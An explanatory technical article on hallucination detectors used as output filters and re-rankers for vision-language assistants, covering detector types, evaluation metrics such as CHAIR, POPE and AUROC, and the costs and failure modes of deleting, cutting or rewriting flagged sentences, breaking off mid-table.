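# Hallucination detectors as output filters and re-rankers for vision-language assistants: methods, costs and failures

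## Filtering, re-ranking and the measures used to judge them

A vision-language assistant is a model that takes an image and a text request and answers in text. Some of its answers contain a hallucination, which is a statement about the image that the image does not support. A hallucination detector is any procedure that scores how likely an answer, or a single checkable claim in it, is to be hallucinated. Some researchers score whole sentences instead of claims. The assistant's operator can act on the score before the user sees anything, for instance by removing a suspect claim or returning a different answer.

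Filtering and re-ranking change which of the assistant's words reach the user, but they don't fix the assistant itself. Evaluating them therefore means measuring both how well the detector separates false claims from true ones and what the answers look like afterwards.

### How an answer outruns the image

Most assistants consist of a vision encoder, an alignment network and a language model (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*). The encoder turns the image into lists of numbers called features, and the alignment network converts them into a form the language model can take in. InstructBLIP, an open assistant that Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024) used for their experiments in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, places the converted features before the user's instruction as if they were words.

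The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image features, the request and the text so far. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until it produces a token that ends the answer. No step checks a token against the image. The image features influence the probabilities, but so does what the model has learned about which words tend to follow which, and the two can favor different tokens.

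Rohrbach and colleagues' *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) shows the competition in captioning systems much simpler than today's assistants. In one example, the caption for a picture with no fork reads "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork". A language model given only the preceding words also ranked "fork" first, whereas a classifier given only the picture predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in four assistants from 2023, tested on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. Roughly half of the objects the assistants made up were among the ten most common in the collection. In photographs with a dining table, more than half of the made-up objects were among the ten that most often appear with one.

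*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested models on images of unexpected things, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where the habitual answer would be a parrot. It kept only the images for which a model favoured the habitual answer when it saw no picture. When shown the picture, eleven open models still favoured the habitual answer on 18% to 36% of the items, and they did so more often when the image was blurred. A clearer image also helped three current commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. But clarity and strength of habit together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between items in the open models, so it is hard to predict which images a model will get wrong.

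*When Words Speak Louder than Images* reports that the wording of a request can change an assistant's final answer even when the assistant has already answered questions about the visual evidence correctly, so better visual perception alone would not solve the problem. The 2026 study used 100 pairs of rewordings for each of five models.

Vision-language assistants tend to rely less on the image as their answers get longer. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared each token's log-probability with the image against its log-probability with the image features set to zero. For LLaVA-1.5, a small open assistant describing COCO photographs, the average gap fell from 0.39 in the first half of the description to 0.07 in the second. For Shikra, another small assistant, it fell from 1.13 to 0.41. For InstructBLIP, the gap stayed near zero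 throughout, so it was not useful as a probe. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) lists among the usual explanations of hallucination that a model relies more on its own earlier text as the answer gets longer.

### Kinds of visual error

An invented photograph shows a grey cat asleep on a chair. A table holds an open laptop with a sticker reading "OSLO" and one white cup to the left of the laptop. An assistant could get this scene wrong in several ways.

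| Kind of error | False statement about the photograph |
|---|---|
| Object | "There is a computer mouse on the table." |
| Attribute | "The cat is black." |
| Count | "Two cups stand on the table." |
| Relation | "The cup is to the right of the laptop." |
| Text in the image | "The sticker says OHIO." |

*HalluScope* (2026) divides these further, for example by separating errors about colour from errors about shape, and wrong counts from wrong comparisons between two quantities.

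The main kind of error depends on the type of image. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had annotators correct long descriptions by Gemini-3-Pro, a commercial model. The main errors were misread text in charts and screenshots, wrong spatial relations in film frames and posters, and wrong colours and object categories in nature photographs. The share of descriptions with at least one error ranged from 26% for nature photographs to 90% for posters, which also had the longest descriptions.

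The base rate, the share of claims that are hallucinations before any filtering, depends just as heavily on the assistant. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people check sentences from several captioning models and found errors in 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences and 26.6% of ShareGPT's. If errors were independent, a six-sentence description with a 6.5% error rate per sentence would contain at least one error about a third of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since Zhao and colleagues found that hallucinations tend to cluster.

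### Four uses of a detector

Suppose the assistant describes the photograph in four sentences: "A grey cat is asleep on a chair. An open laptop stands on the table. A computer mouse lies beside it. There is also a white cup." The third sentence is false, and the mistake is typical because laptops and mice often appear together.

The simplest use of a detector is as a filter, which withholds output whose score crosses a threshold. If the mouse sentence's score crosses it, the filter deletes that sentence and the user reads the other three. A stricter filter withholds the whole answer. Both filters can only remove text, so no threshold can add an object that the assistant failed to mention. If the filter flags the cup by mistake, the user loses a true sentence.

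With a re-ranker, the assistant writes N complete descriptions, the detector scores each, and the user gets the one with the best score. This method is called best-of-N. Gunjal and colleagues used N = 16 and N = 64, and scored each description by averaging the detector's scores over its sentences. Re-ranking removes the mouse only if at least one candidate leaves it out and the detector gives that candidate the best score.

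Selection can also happen while the assistant is writing. In *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) sample several candidates for the next sentence, score each together with the text so far, keep the best and continue from there. After the laptop sentence, the sentence about the mouse would be scored against, say, one about the cup. If it scored lower, it would be dropped, and later sentences could not build on it. If scoring happens only after every answer is finished, the procedure is the same as best-of-N.

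Resampling starts with a single answer and rewrites part of it only if the detector flags an error. If the detector flags the mouse sentence, the assistant goes back to an earlier point and writes a new continuation. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) calls its version retrospective resampling. The new continuation can repeat the error or introduce another.

All four leave the assistant's weights and next-token probabilities unchanged. Training methods change the weights. Gunjal and colleagues also used training, to make accurate passages more likely and inaccurate ones less likely. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares decoding methods that shift the token probabilities as the assistant writes.

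### Right and wrong flags

A detector's result is "positive" when it flags a claim as a hallucination and "negative" when it does not. Either result can be right or wrong.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | true positive (TP) | miss (FN) |
| Correct claim | false alarm (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Three ratios follow from the table:

- Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of hallucinations that the detector catches. Many papers call it recall.
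- False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of correct claims that it flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are right.

If the detector flags the mouse and the cup in the four-sentence answer, its detection rate is 1/1, its false-alarm rate 1/3 and its precision 1/2. The retention rate, the share of claims that the filter lets through, is also 1/2.

Papers define "positive" differently, which often causes confusion. *MetaToken* (2024) codes a hallucinated object as 1 and a real one as 0, which matches the table. Papers on answer verifiers often use "positive" for an answer that the verifier accepts, so a miss in the table is a false positive in those papers.

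Precision depends on the base rate of false sentences as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector catches 80% of false sentences and flags 10% of true ones. At ShareGPT's error rate, 266 of every 1,000 sentences are false. The detector flags about 213 of them along with 73 true sentences, for a precision of 74%. At GPT-5's rate, only 65 are false. The same detector flags 52 of them along with about 94 true sentences, so precision drops to 36%, and nearly two thirds of what it removes from the better assistant's answers is correct.

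Unlike all these figures, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen correct claim, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, though some researchers multiply by 100. AUROC can be used to compare detectors whose scores come from different sources, such as a second model's judgement or the assistant's own probabilities. The with-and-without-image gap used by Zhao and colleagues reached an AUROC of only 0.588 for detecting hallucinated objects in 50 photographs. The best detector that Saito and colleagues tested, Gemini-3-Pro, averaged 79.8 out of 100 across eight captioning models. However, a deployed filter uses a single threshold, and at that threshold two detectors with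 equal AUROC can raise very different numbers of false alarms.

A detector's score also depends on whether sentences or tokens are counted. DetailVerifyBench counts a sentence as hallucinated if any token in it is wrong, so a detector that flags the wrong word in a hallucinated sentence gets full credit at sentence level and none at token level.

### Measuring what the user receives

The oldest measure in common use is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. A program uses a synonym list to find every mention of COCO's 80 object types, then compares the mentions with the photograph's labels and human-written captions. The captions matter because they can mention objects that the labels miss, such as a coffee table, which COCO doesn't label even though it labels dining tables.

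- CHAIR_I = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned.
- CHAIR_S = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions. The 2018 definition counts sentences; later work, including that of Li and colleagues, counts whole captions.
- Object recall = real objects mentioned / all real objects in the image.

Suppose the invented photograph contains eight COCO objects. The assistant mentioned the cat, chair, table, laptop and cup, but not the book, potted plant or clock. The table shows how different cuts change the scores.

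| What the user receives | CHAIR_I | Hallucinated object present? (for CHAIR_S) | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | 1/6 = 17% | yes | 5/8 = 63% |
| Mouse sentence deleted | 0/5 = 0% | no | 5/8 = 63% |
| Laptop sentence deleted by mistake | 1/4 = 25% | yes | 3/8 = 38% |
| First sentence only | 0/2 = 0% | no | 2/8 = 25% |
| Empty answer | 0/0 | no | 0/8 = 0% |

A false alarm can make CHAIR_I worse, because the same hallucination now sits among fewer true objects.

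CHAIR checks only whether the objects mentioned are in the image, so a caption that gets a cat's color wrong would pass. Its scores also depend on the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the average length rose from 64 to 91 words and CHAIR_S rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Comparing two filters by CHAIR therefore means little unless the prompts and output lengths are similar.

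AMBER, a benchmark by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), widens the list of objects to 337 types, including background items such as the floor, on 1,004 images. Its descriptive part has four measures. CHAIR is the share of objects mentioned in an answer that are hallucinated, and Hal is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated object. Cover is object recall. Cog is the share of mentioned objects that are on a list of objects likely to be hallucinated for that image. AMBER computes each measure per answer and then averages, whereas the 2018 formula for CHAIR_I pools the objects from all answers first, so the two CHAIR scores can differ on the same answers. Cover is also not comparable with recall on COCO. Mañas and colleagues measured 81.3% recall on COCO and 49.3% Cover on AMBER for the same LLaVA-1.5 with ordinary decoding.

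AMBER also includes yes/no questions about existence, attributes and relations. It calculates precision and recall on the questions whose true answer is "no", and combines them into F1, their harmonic mean. The overall AMBER Score is ½ × (1 − CHAIR + F1), which does not include Cover.

POPE, from Li and colleagues, consists entirely of yes/no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", half about objects that are present and half about absent ones. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most common objects, or from those that most often appear with the objects in the picture. The third is the adversarial method, and for the invented photograph it might well produce a question about a mouse. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a widely used version with 27,000 questions over three image collections.

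In POPE, "positive" means "yes", so a hallucination is a false positive and recall is the share of real objects that the assistant confirms. An assistant that says "yes" every time scores 50% accuracy and an F1 of 67%. MultiModal-GPT, one of the models in the original test, had almost exactly these scores on the random draw. POPE is also a poor predictor of hallucination in descriptions. Mañas and colleagues tested two methods whose developers had evaluated them on visual questions, and both led to more hallucination than ordinary decoding in descriptions of COCO photographs.

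The bottom row of the table shows the weakness that matters most for filters. An assistant that always returned an empty answer would have a CHAIR_S of zero, the best possible score. Its CHAIR_I and AMBER's CHAIR would be 0/0. If an evaluator recorded that as zero because nothing false appeared, both scores would also be perfect, as would AMBER's Hal. Refusing to describe only some photographs has a similar but milder effect, because each refusal counts as a caption without hallucinations in CHAIR_S and is left out of CHAIR_I.

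Object recall reveals when a system has lowered its hallucination score by saying less, since an empty description has zero recall. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports recall alongside CHAIR for this reason, and Mañas and colleagues report caption length as a further check. These checks are warranted, as Fazli and colleagues found that lower hallucination scores went together with lower recall. But recall counts only objects, so a filter that cut "grey", "open" and "white" from the description of the cat, the laptop and the cup would leave recall at 63%, although the user would know less about the picture.

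## How detectors score an answer against an image

For the invented photograph of the cat and the laptop, a useful detector has to give the sentence "A computer mouse lies beside it" a higher hallucination score than "There is also a white cup." Researchers have built five main kinds of detector, which differ in what they compute and in how much extra computation and access to the assistant they need.

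| Kind of detector | What goes in | What comes out | Extra model runs | Access to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text similarity | Image and text | One similarity score | One for each of two encoders | Its answer only |
| Second model as judge | Image and answer | A score per answer, sentence or word | At least one per item scored | Its answer only |
| Claim-checking pipeline | Image and answer | A verdict on each claim | One step to extract the claims, then at least one run per claim | Its answer only |
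| Probe | Numbers the assistant produced while writing | A score per answer or word | Usually none | Token probabilities or internal features |
| Disagreement between samples | Image, question and sometimes altered copies of the image | One score per question | Often ten or more new answers, plus a comparison of their meanings | Repeated sampling; some versions also use token probabilities |

A yes/no verdict takes about one pass through a network, whereas generating a new answer takes one pass for every token.

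### Image-text similarity

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. Its developers trained them to give a picture and its matching caption similar lists of numbers. CLIPScore, as *Unifying Vision-Language Latents for Zero-label Image Caption Enhancement* (2025) defines it, is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

CLIPScore = (e_image · e_text) / (‖e_image‖ ‖e_text‖)

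The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a low value suggests a mismatch. Computing it requires no labelled hallucinations and no human-written caption.

CLIPScore gives the whole text a single number, so a long description with one invented mouse can still score well because almost everything else in it matches the picture. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) warns that CLIPScore may be inadequate on its own when a caption's errors are subtle and infrequent, as they are when a filter checks a good assistant. *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) proposes a finer-grained version of the score. It also argues that a weak vision encoder does not necessarily cause invented objects. If so, the encoder's features may contain enough information to expose some of the assistant's errors.

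### A second model as judge

A judge receives the image and answer together, so it can relate specific words to parts of the image. Some developers train a judge on labelled answers, as Gunjal and colleagues did with their sentence-level reward model. *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026) fine-tunes models to list the hallucinated words in captions of aerial images. It measures precision and detection rate against the true list, counting a word or phrase only if it matches in full.

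Other operators simply put a question to a general vision-language model. In *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs* (Azachi, Eliyahu and colleagues, 2025), the prompt asks whether a sentence is correct according to the image and demands a "Yes" or "No". The score comes from the probabilities of the two words:

P(correct) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the sentence scores 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A filter would use 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 as the hallucination score. Azachi and colleagues tried two judges: the LLaVA model that generated the description, and PaliGemma, a separate open model. When an assistant judges its own answer, the score is often called P(True).

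Judges also label the answers in many tests of other detectors. *FaithSCAN* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B to decide whether each answer was a hallucination. The model's labels matched people's on 95% to 99% of the 100 answers checked in each dataset. But the judge also had the correct reference answer, which isn't available at deployment, so it would probably be less accurate there.

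### Checking claims one at a time

A claim-checking pipeline first uses a language model to split the answer into claims. For the four-sentence description, these might include "there is a cat", "the cat is grey" and "there is a computer mouse". An object detector, which locates given objects in a picture, can check the first and third. A question-answering model can check the second by answering "What color is the cat?" The pipeline then compares each result with the corresponding claim.

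*Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* uses a simple version for captions. GPT-4o extracts the objects from a caption. Each object gets three verdicts on whether it exists in the image, and its score is the fraction that are "no". The caption's hallucination rate is the average of these scores. The sample description mentions six objects, so if all three verdicts were "no" for the mouse and one was wrongly "no" for the cup, the rate would be (1 + 1/3) / 6 = 22%.

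Pipeline detectors judge each claim separately, so a filter can delete a false claim about a mouse and keep a true one about a cup. But pipelines take a lot of compute, and as Tong and colleagues point out, an error in one component carries through to the final verdict.

Even with a perfect visual check, a detector can flag a correct caption if it extracts a claim the caption doesn't make. For example, "a bench for people to sit on" doesn't claim that any people are present, but a pipeline that extracts "there are people" will flag it when there are none. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, labelled 25,497 object mentions in captions that five open models wrote for COCO photographs. They separated real claims from mentions that state a purpose, deny an object, hedge, or describe a picture of something. CHAIR, which matches words against a list, counted 46% to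 54% of these non-claims as hallucinations. THRONE, which uses a language model to judge whether the caption implies each object, counted 48% to 55%. The language model correctly excluded most denials, such as "no cars are visible", but still counted about half or more of the hedges as hallucinations.

### Probes on the assistant's own computation

A probe scores an answer using numbers that the assistant already produces while writing. The simplest probes need no training. One uses the negative logarithm of the probability that the assistant gave to the chosen token as the score, so unlikely tokens score high. Another uses the entropy of the probabilities over all possible tokens, which is high when the assistant spreads probability over many tokens.

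Azachi and colleagues summarized the token probabilities of each statement by their mean, standard deviation and a few other statistics, and fed these to standard classifiers such as logistic regression. They used 1,400 statements from descriptions by LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, 42.9% of them hallucinated. That rate is artificially high because the researchers kept only descriptions with at least one hallucination. LLaVA's own yes/no judgement of the same statements did slightly better than the classifiers, and combining the two worked better than either alone.

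Other probes use hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the assistant computes for each token. Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026), in *EnsemHalDet*, average a layer's hidden states e_t over the T tokens of an answer, shorten the result with a standard compression method and apply logistic regression:

ē = (1/T) Σ e_t

P(hallucination) = σ(w · ē + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

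Training on labelled answers sets the weights w and the constant b. If w · ē + b is 1.1, the probability of hallucination is 0.75. EnsemHalDet trains one such probe per layer and one per attention head, a component that controls how much each token draws on the others. It keeps up to ten probes and combines their outputs with another logistic regression.

MTRE (Multi-Token Reliability Estimation) adds up evidence over the first ten tokens of an answer. Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai (2025), in *Diverging Towards Hallucination*, train a small network that converts the logits at position i, the raw scores behind the token probabilities, into a probability p_i that the answer is truthful. MTRE then sums the log-odds:

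Λ = Σ log(p_i / (1 − p_i))

The answer passes if Λ is at least zero. With p = 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 for the first three tokens, Λ = 1.386 + 0.405 − 0.847 = 0.944, so the answer would pass. A fourth token with p = 0.2 would lower the sum to −0.442, and the detector would flag the answer even though the first token alone would have passed. The sum treats the tokens as independent evidence, which the researchers assumed to keep the method tractable. A ten-token limit suits short answers better than descriptions, since the mouse in the example appears only in the third sentence.

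Tong and colleagues' detector, FaithSCAN, combines token probabilities and hidden states with features from the vision encoder. A small network compresses each source to 64 numbers, gives each source a learned weight and outputs one probability. In their tests, most of the useful information came from the token-level signals. Visual features alone were weak predictors, but adding them noticeably improved detection on POPE, which asks whether an object is present.

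All three trained probes need labelled answers and access to the model's internals. An operator who can use the assistant only through a company's API may get token probabilities, but usually not hidden states. A trained probe is also specific to one assistant. *HalluWord* (2026) labels individual words in six models' answers to the same questions, and includes tests of whether a detector works on a model without labelled answers.

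### Disagreement between repeated answers

If an assistant is guessing, it may guess differently each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a score for text-only models. Their method samples several answers to the same question and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which a language model or a smaller entailment model decides. The score is the entropy over the groups:

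SE = −Σ p_j log p_j

Here p_j is the probability of group j. The standard version calculates it from token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of samples in each group, so it needs only the text.

Suppose the user asks what color the cat is, and ten samples give:

| Answer | Samples |
|---|---|
| "Grey" | 3 |
| "The cat is grey" | 2 |
| "It's a grey cat" | 2 |
| "Black" | 2 |
| "White" | 1 |

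The first three answers mean the same thing in the context of the question, so the groups have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the semantic entropy (SE) is 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80. If every wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be 1.56, and the assistant would seem much less certain than it is. For ten answers, SE ranges from 0, when they all share one meaning, to 2.30, when they all have different meanings.

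The grouping can be too strict. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, some answers gave a full date and others only the year, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

Long answers need another step, because two descriptions of the same photograph can differ just because they mention different things. Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. *UniVRSE* (2025) does the same for medical image reports. This approach requires the computation of both claim-checking and repeated sampling.

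Semantic entropy ignores the image except through the answers. Vision-amplified semantic entropy (VASE), a method for medical images, also samples answers to altered copies of the image. In the notation of Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025), in *HEDGE*:

VASE = SE(softmax(s_clean + α(s_clean − s_noisy)))

The lists s_clean and s_noisy hold each group's probability with the original and the altered images. Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1, and α is usually 1. In the cat example, s_clean is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If s_noisy were the same, VASE would be 1.06. If s_noisy were (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), VASE would fall to 0.94, because the preference for "grey" weakened when the image got worse, which suggests that the preference came from the image. But VASE is zero if every answer to every version of the image falls into one group, even if the assistant ignored the image.

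HEDGE is a testing framework that runs semantic entropy, VASE and a third score, RadFlag, on the same samples. It generates one baseline answer, n answers for the original image and n for altered versions that are slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled, recolored or noisy, so n = 10 requires 21 answers. RadFlag is the share of sampled answers whose meaning differs from that of the baseline. Gautam and colleagues varied n from 1 to 30. At n = 1, semantic entropy is useless because one answer always forms one group, but VASE reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.75. Increasing n beyond about 10 to 15 usually raised AUROC by no more than 0.01 to 0.02.

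Grouping 21 answers by entailment can take 420 comparisons, since each pair needs a check in both directions. Encoding each answer once and grouping those with similar encodings takes less computation. Neither method was consistently better. *VIHD* (2026) intervenes on the visual information inside the assistant's layers instead of changing the image file, so it needs access to the assistant's internals.

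### Accuracy within and between studies

Each row below compares two detectors on the same answers with the same labels. Scores are AUROC.

| Study | Test set and assistant | Proposed or featured detector | Strongest rival in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miyazato and colleagues | CRAG-MM, image questions; Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EnsemHalDet 0.874 | MHAD, another probe, 0.867 |
| Miyazato and colleagues | MMMU-Pro, questions from many academic subjects; Llama-3.2-11B | EnsemHalDet 0.860 | MHAD 0.889 |
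| Zollicoffer and colleagues | Counting overlapping circles; average of four models | MTRE 0.924 | First-token probe 0.871 |
| Zollicoffer and colleagues | MathVista, mathematics with images; average of four models | MTRE 0.713 | First-token probe 0.714 |
| Tong and colleagues | HaloQuest, including questions with false premises; Qwen3-VL-8B | FaithSCAN 0.829 | Logistic regression 0.795 |
| Tong and colleagues | VQA v2, everyday photographs; Qwen3-VL-8B | FaithSCAN 0.695 | P(True) 0.777 |
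| Farquhar and colleagues | Text-only questions; average of 30 task-model pairs | Semantic entropy 0.790 | P(True) 0.698 |
| Gautam and colleagues | KvasirVQA-x1, endoscopy; Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VASE 0.891 | Semantic entropy 0.876 |
| Gautam and colleagues | VQA-RAD, radiology; LLaVA-Med | VASE 0.725 | Semantic entropy 0.753 |

Scores in different rows are not comparable, because the questions, assistants and labels all differ. Semantic entropy, for example, reached 0.790 on text and 0.876 on short answers about endoscopy images, but only 0.53 to 0.68 in the nine combinations of model and dataset that Tong and colleagues tested. They attribute the low scores to long, detailed answers, which are hard to group by meaning.

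The new detectors' advantages are often small. FaithSCAN had the highest AUROC in only three of those nine combinations, although Tong and colleagues describe it as significantly outperforming existing methods. EnsemHalDet leads MHAD by 0.007 on CRAG-MM with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but scores varied by about 0.02 between repetitions. Ensembling also adds little to its accuracy. With hidden states from Llama-3.2-11B, the best single-layer probe scored 0.857 on CRAG-MM and the ensemble scored 0.860. The single probe dropped to 0.755 without the compression step.

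The labels also affect what a probe learns. The EnsemHalDet tests counted an answer as hallucinated if GPT-4o-mini marked it incorrect against a reference. On CRAG-MM, 80% to 84% of answers were labeled hallucinated. Many of these errors may reflect missing knowledge rather than a misread image, so a high AUROC on CRAG-MM doesn't show that the probe can detect invented objects.

Probes also transfer poorly between datasets. Tong and colleagues trained FaithSCAN on HalLoc-VQA, a set of questions about objects and scenes, and tested it on HaloQuest, where some questions ask about things that are not in the image. AUROC was 0.508, 0.393 and 0.412 on the three assistants, which is no better than chance. Training on all the datasets together raised the scores to between 0.697 and 0.796. Repeated sampling avoids this problem because it needs no labels, but it has to generate new answers every time.

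An even simpler baseline casts doubt on some of the untrained probes. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them on six open models describing 5,000 COCO photographs. The best probe, SVAR, which sums the attention from a word's token to the image, averaged an AUROC of 0.813. The baseline, a word's position divided by the caption's length, averaged 0.805 without using the image or the meaning of the text. Hallucinations tend to come late in captions, and several probes depended on position. When the researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first, hallucinations appeared earlier and SVAR's performance fell to near chance.

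Trained probes seem more reliable. When Hsu and colleagues compared claims at matched positions in the caption, a hidden-state probe still scored 0.76 to 0.89, depending on the assistant.

### Confident answers that ignore the image

A token's probability depends on the preceding text as well as the image, so after a sentence about a laptop, the assistant can assign a high probability to the word "mouse" even if nothing in the picture supports it.

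Azachi and colleagues fed LLaVA's descriptions back into the same model without the image and recorded the probability of each token again. Within a statement, the rank correlation between the probabilities with and without the image averaged 0.744. A score based on token probability therefore partly measures how predictable the wording is.

Chen and colleagues tested whether this causes misses. They gave the assistant its own caption with a blank grey image and classed a hallucination as language-based if the assistant still produced the object. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the probes that used internal features beat token probability and entropy on these errors by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which roughly averages precision over all detection rates. On errors that depended on the image, the token-based scores did about as well as the internal-feature probes.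 Combining all seven probes with word position worked best, with an AUPRC of 0.71 against about 0.51 for position alone.

Repeated sampling similarly fails on errors that the assistant makes every time. If it misreads "OSLO" as "OHIO" in all ten samples, semantic entropy is zero and the detector misses the error. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that semantic entropy detects what they call confabulations, wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

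A judge with its own view of the image can catch such an error, provided it doesn't misread the sticker in the same way.

### From AUROC to a working filter

AUROC is the standard way to rank detectors. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of sixteen methods, uses it as the primary metric and reports compute use separately. But a filter runs at a single threshold, usually one with few false alarms, and the ranking at that threshold can differ from the AUROC ranking. When Chen and colleagues tested two probes on the same LLaVA-1.5-7B captions, SVAR had a higher AUROC than Internal Confidence (0.811 against 0.786) but a lower AUPRC (0.519 against 0.575).

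AUROC also doesn't account for the base rate of hallucinations. Hsu and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 10% of correct object claims. At that setting, Lookback Lens, a trained probe on attention patterns, caught 54% of hallucinations by LLaVA-1.5 and 71% of those by the newer LLaVA-OneVision-2. The table applies these rates to 1,000 object mentions from each model's ordinary captions.

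| Per 1,000 object mentions | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-OneVision-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 278 | 54 |
| Hallucinations flagged | 150 | 39 |
| Correct claims flagged | 71 | 90 |
| Mentions that are not claims, flagged | 5 | 35 |
| Share of flags that are right (precision) | 66% | 24% |

The probe catches a larger share of the newer model's hallucinations, but about three quarters of its flags are wrong, partly because the newer model hallucinates less often. The newer model also more often hedges about objects, says they are absent or describes pictures of them, and the probe flags 80% of such mentions. Adding many examples of these mentions to the training data cut that figure to 7%, but the detection rate fell from 71% to 61%.

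## Screening a single answer: deleting, cutting, refusing or rewriting

When a detector flags a sentence, the operator still has to decide what to do with the rest of the answer. Suppose the assistant describes the photograph of the cat and the laptop as follows: "A grey cat is asleep on a chair. An open laptop stands on the table. A computer mouse lies beside it. It is black and has a cable. There is also a white cup." The detector flags the third sentence.

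| Response to the flag | What the user reads | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentence | The other four sentences | "It is black" now describes the laptop |
| Cut the answer there | The cat and the laptop | The true sentence about the cup is gone |
| Refuse | A message that the assistant is unsure | All three true sentences are gone |
| Rewrite | A corrected description | The new text can contain new errors |

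Deletion keeps the most original text, but it works well only when no later sentence depends on the deleted one. Here the user would read that the laptop is black and has a cable, which the assistant never claimed. Similarly, if a false alarm led the filter to delete the laptop sentence, the mouse would seem to lie beside the cat or the chair.

False sentences often depend on each other. *ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues) gives the example of an assistant that mentions apples in a picture that has none. Because the assistant continues from its own text, it may then describe where the apples are relative to other objects. A filter that deletes only the first mention leaves that description in place.

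A filter can split the answer into self-contained claims, delete the flagged ones and have a language model write up the rest in an extra step. Some claim-deletion methods also give a statistical guarantee on the remaining errors.

### Cutting at the first unsupported sentence

Evidence-Guided Visual Claim Admission (EGVCA), the method in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (Han, Cho and Hong, 2026), avoids dangling references by cutting. After the assistant finishes its description as usual, EGVCA measures how much the image raised the probability of each sentence. Han and colleagues call each sentence a claim, although a sentence such as "An open laptop stands on the table" makes at least three claims.

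The first step is to compute the average log-likelihood of the n tokens in sentence c:

ℓ(c | image) = (1/n) Σ log p(token | image, request, earlier text)

The same assistant then scores the same sentence with a blank input, in which every value of the preprocessed image is zero. The evidence for the sentence is the difference:

E(c) = ℓ(c | image) − ℓ(c | blank)

Averaging over tokens keeps long sentences from scoring higher just because they are long. Suppose the laptop sentence averages −0.80 with the photograph and −1.40 with the blank, so E = 0.60. The mouse sentence might average −0.90 and −1.00, so E is only 0.10, because a sentence about a laptop makes a mouse likely with or without the picture.

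Three rules turn the scores into a filter:

- The first sentence always stays, so that the user never gets an empty answer.
- Each later sentence stays if E is at least a threshold τ.
- At the first sentence below τ, the filter discards that sentence and everything after it.

With τ = 0.25, a sentence passes only if the image raises its typical token probability by a factor of at least e^0.25, or about 1.28. The laptop sentence passes and the mouse sentence fails, so the user reads only about the cat and the laptop. The filter discards "It is black and has a cable" along with the mouse, as intended, but it also discards the cup.

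The score has two weaknesses as a detector. Zhao and colleagues' token-level version of the same gap did only slightly better than chance in their small test. Averaging can hide a single false word in a sentence that the image otherwise supports, such as a dog added to the sentence about the cat.

The choice of comparison input matters somewhat. On LLaVA-1.5, a black image worked about as well as the zero input, with a CHAIR_I of 5.59% against 5.77%, while a different COCO photograph raised it to 6.63%.

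Han and colleagues tested the method on three small open assistants, using 500 COCO photographs in each of three runs. They compared it with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

| Assistant | τ | CHAIR_S, uncut | CHAIR_S, cut | CHAIR_I, uncut | CHAIR_I, cut |
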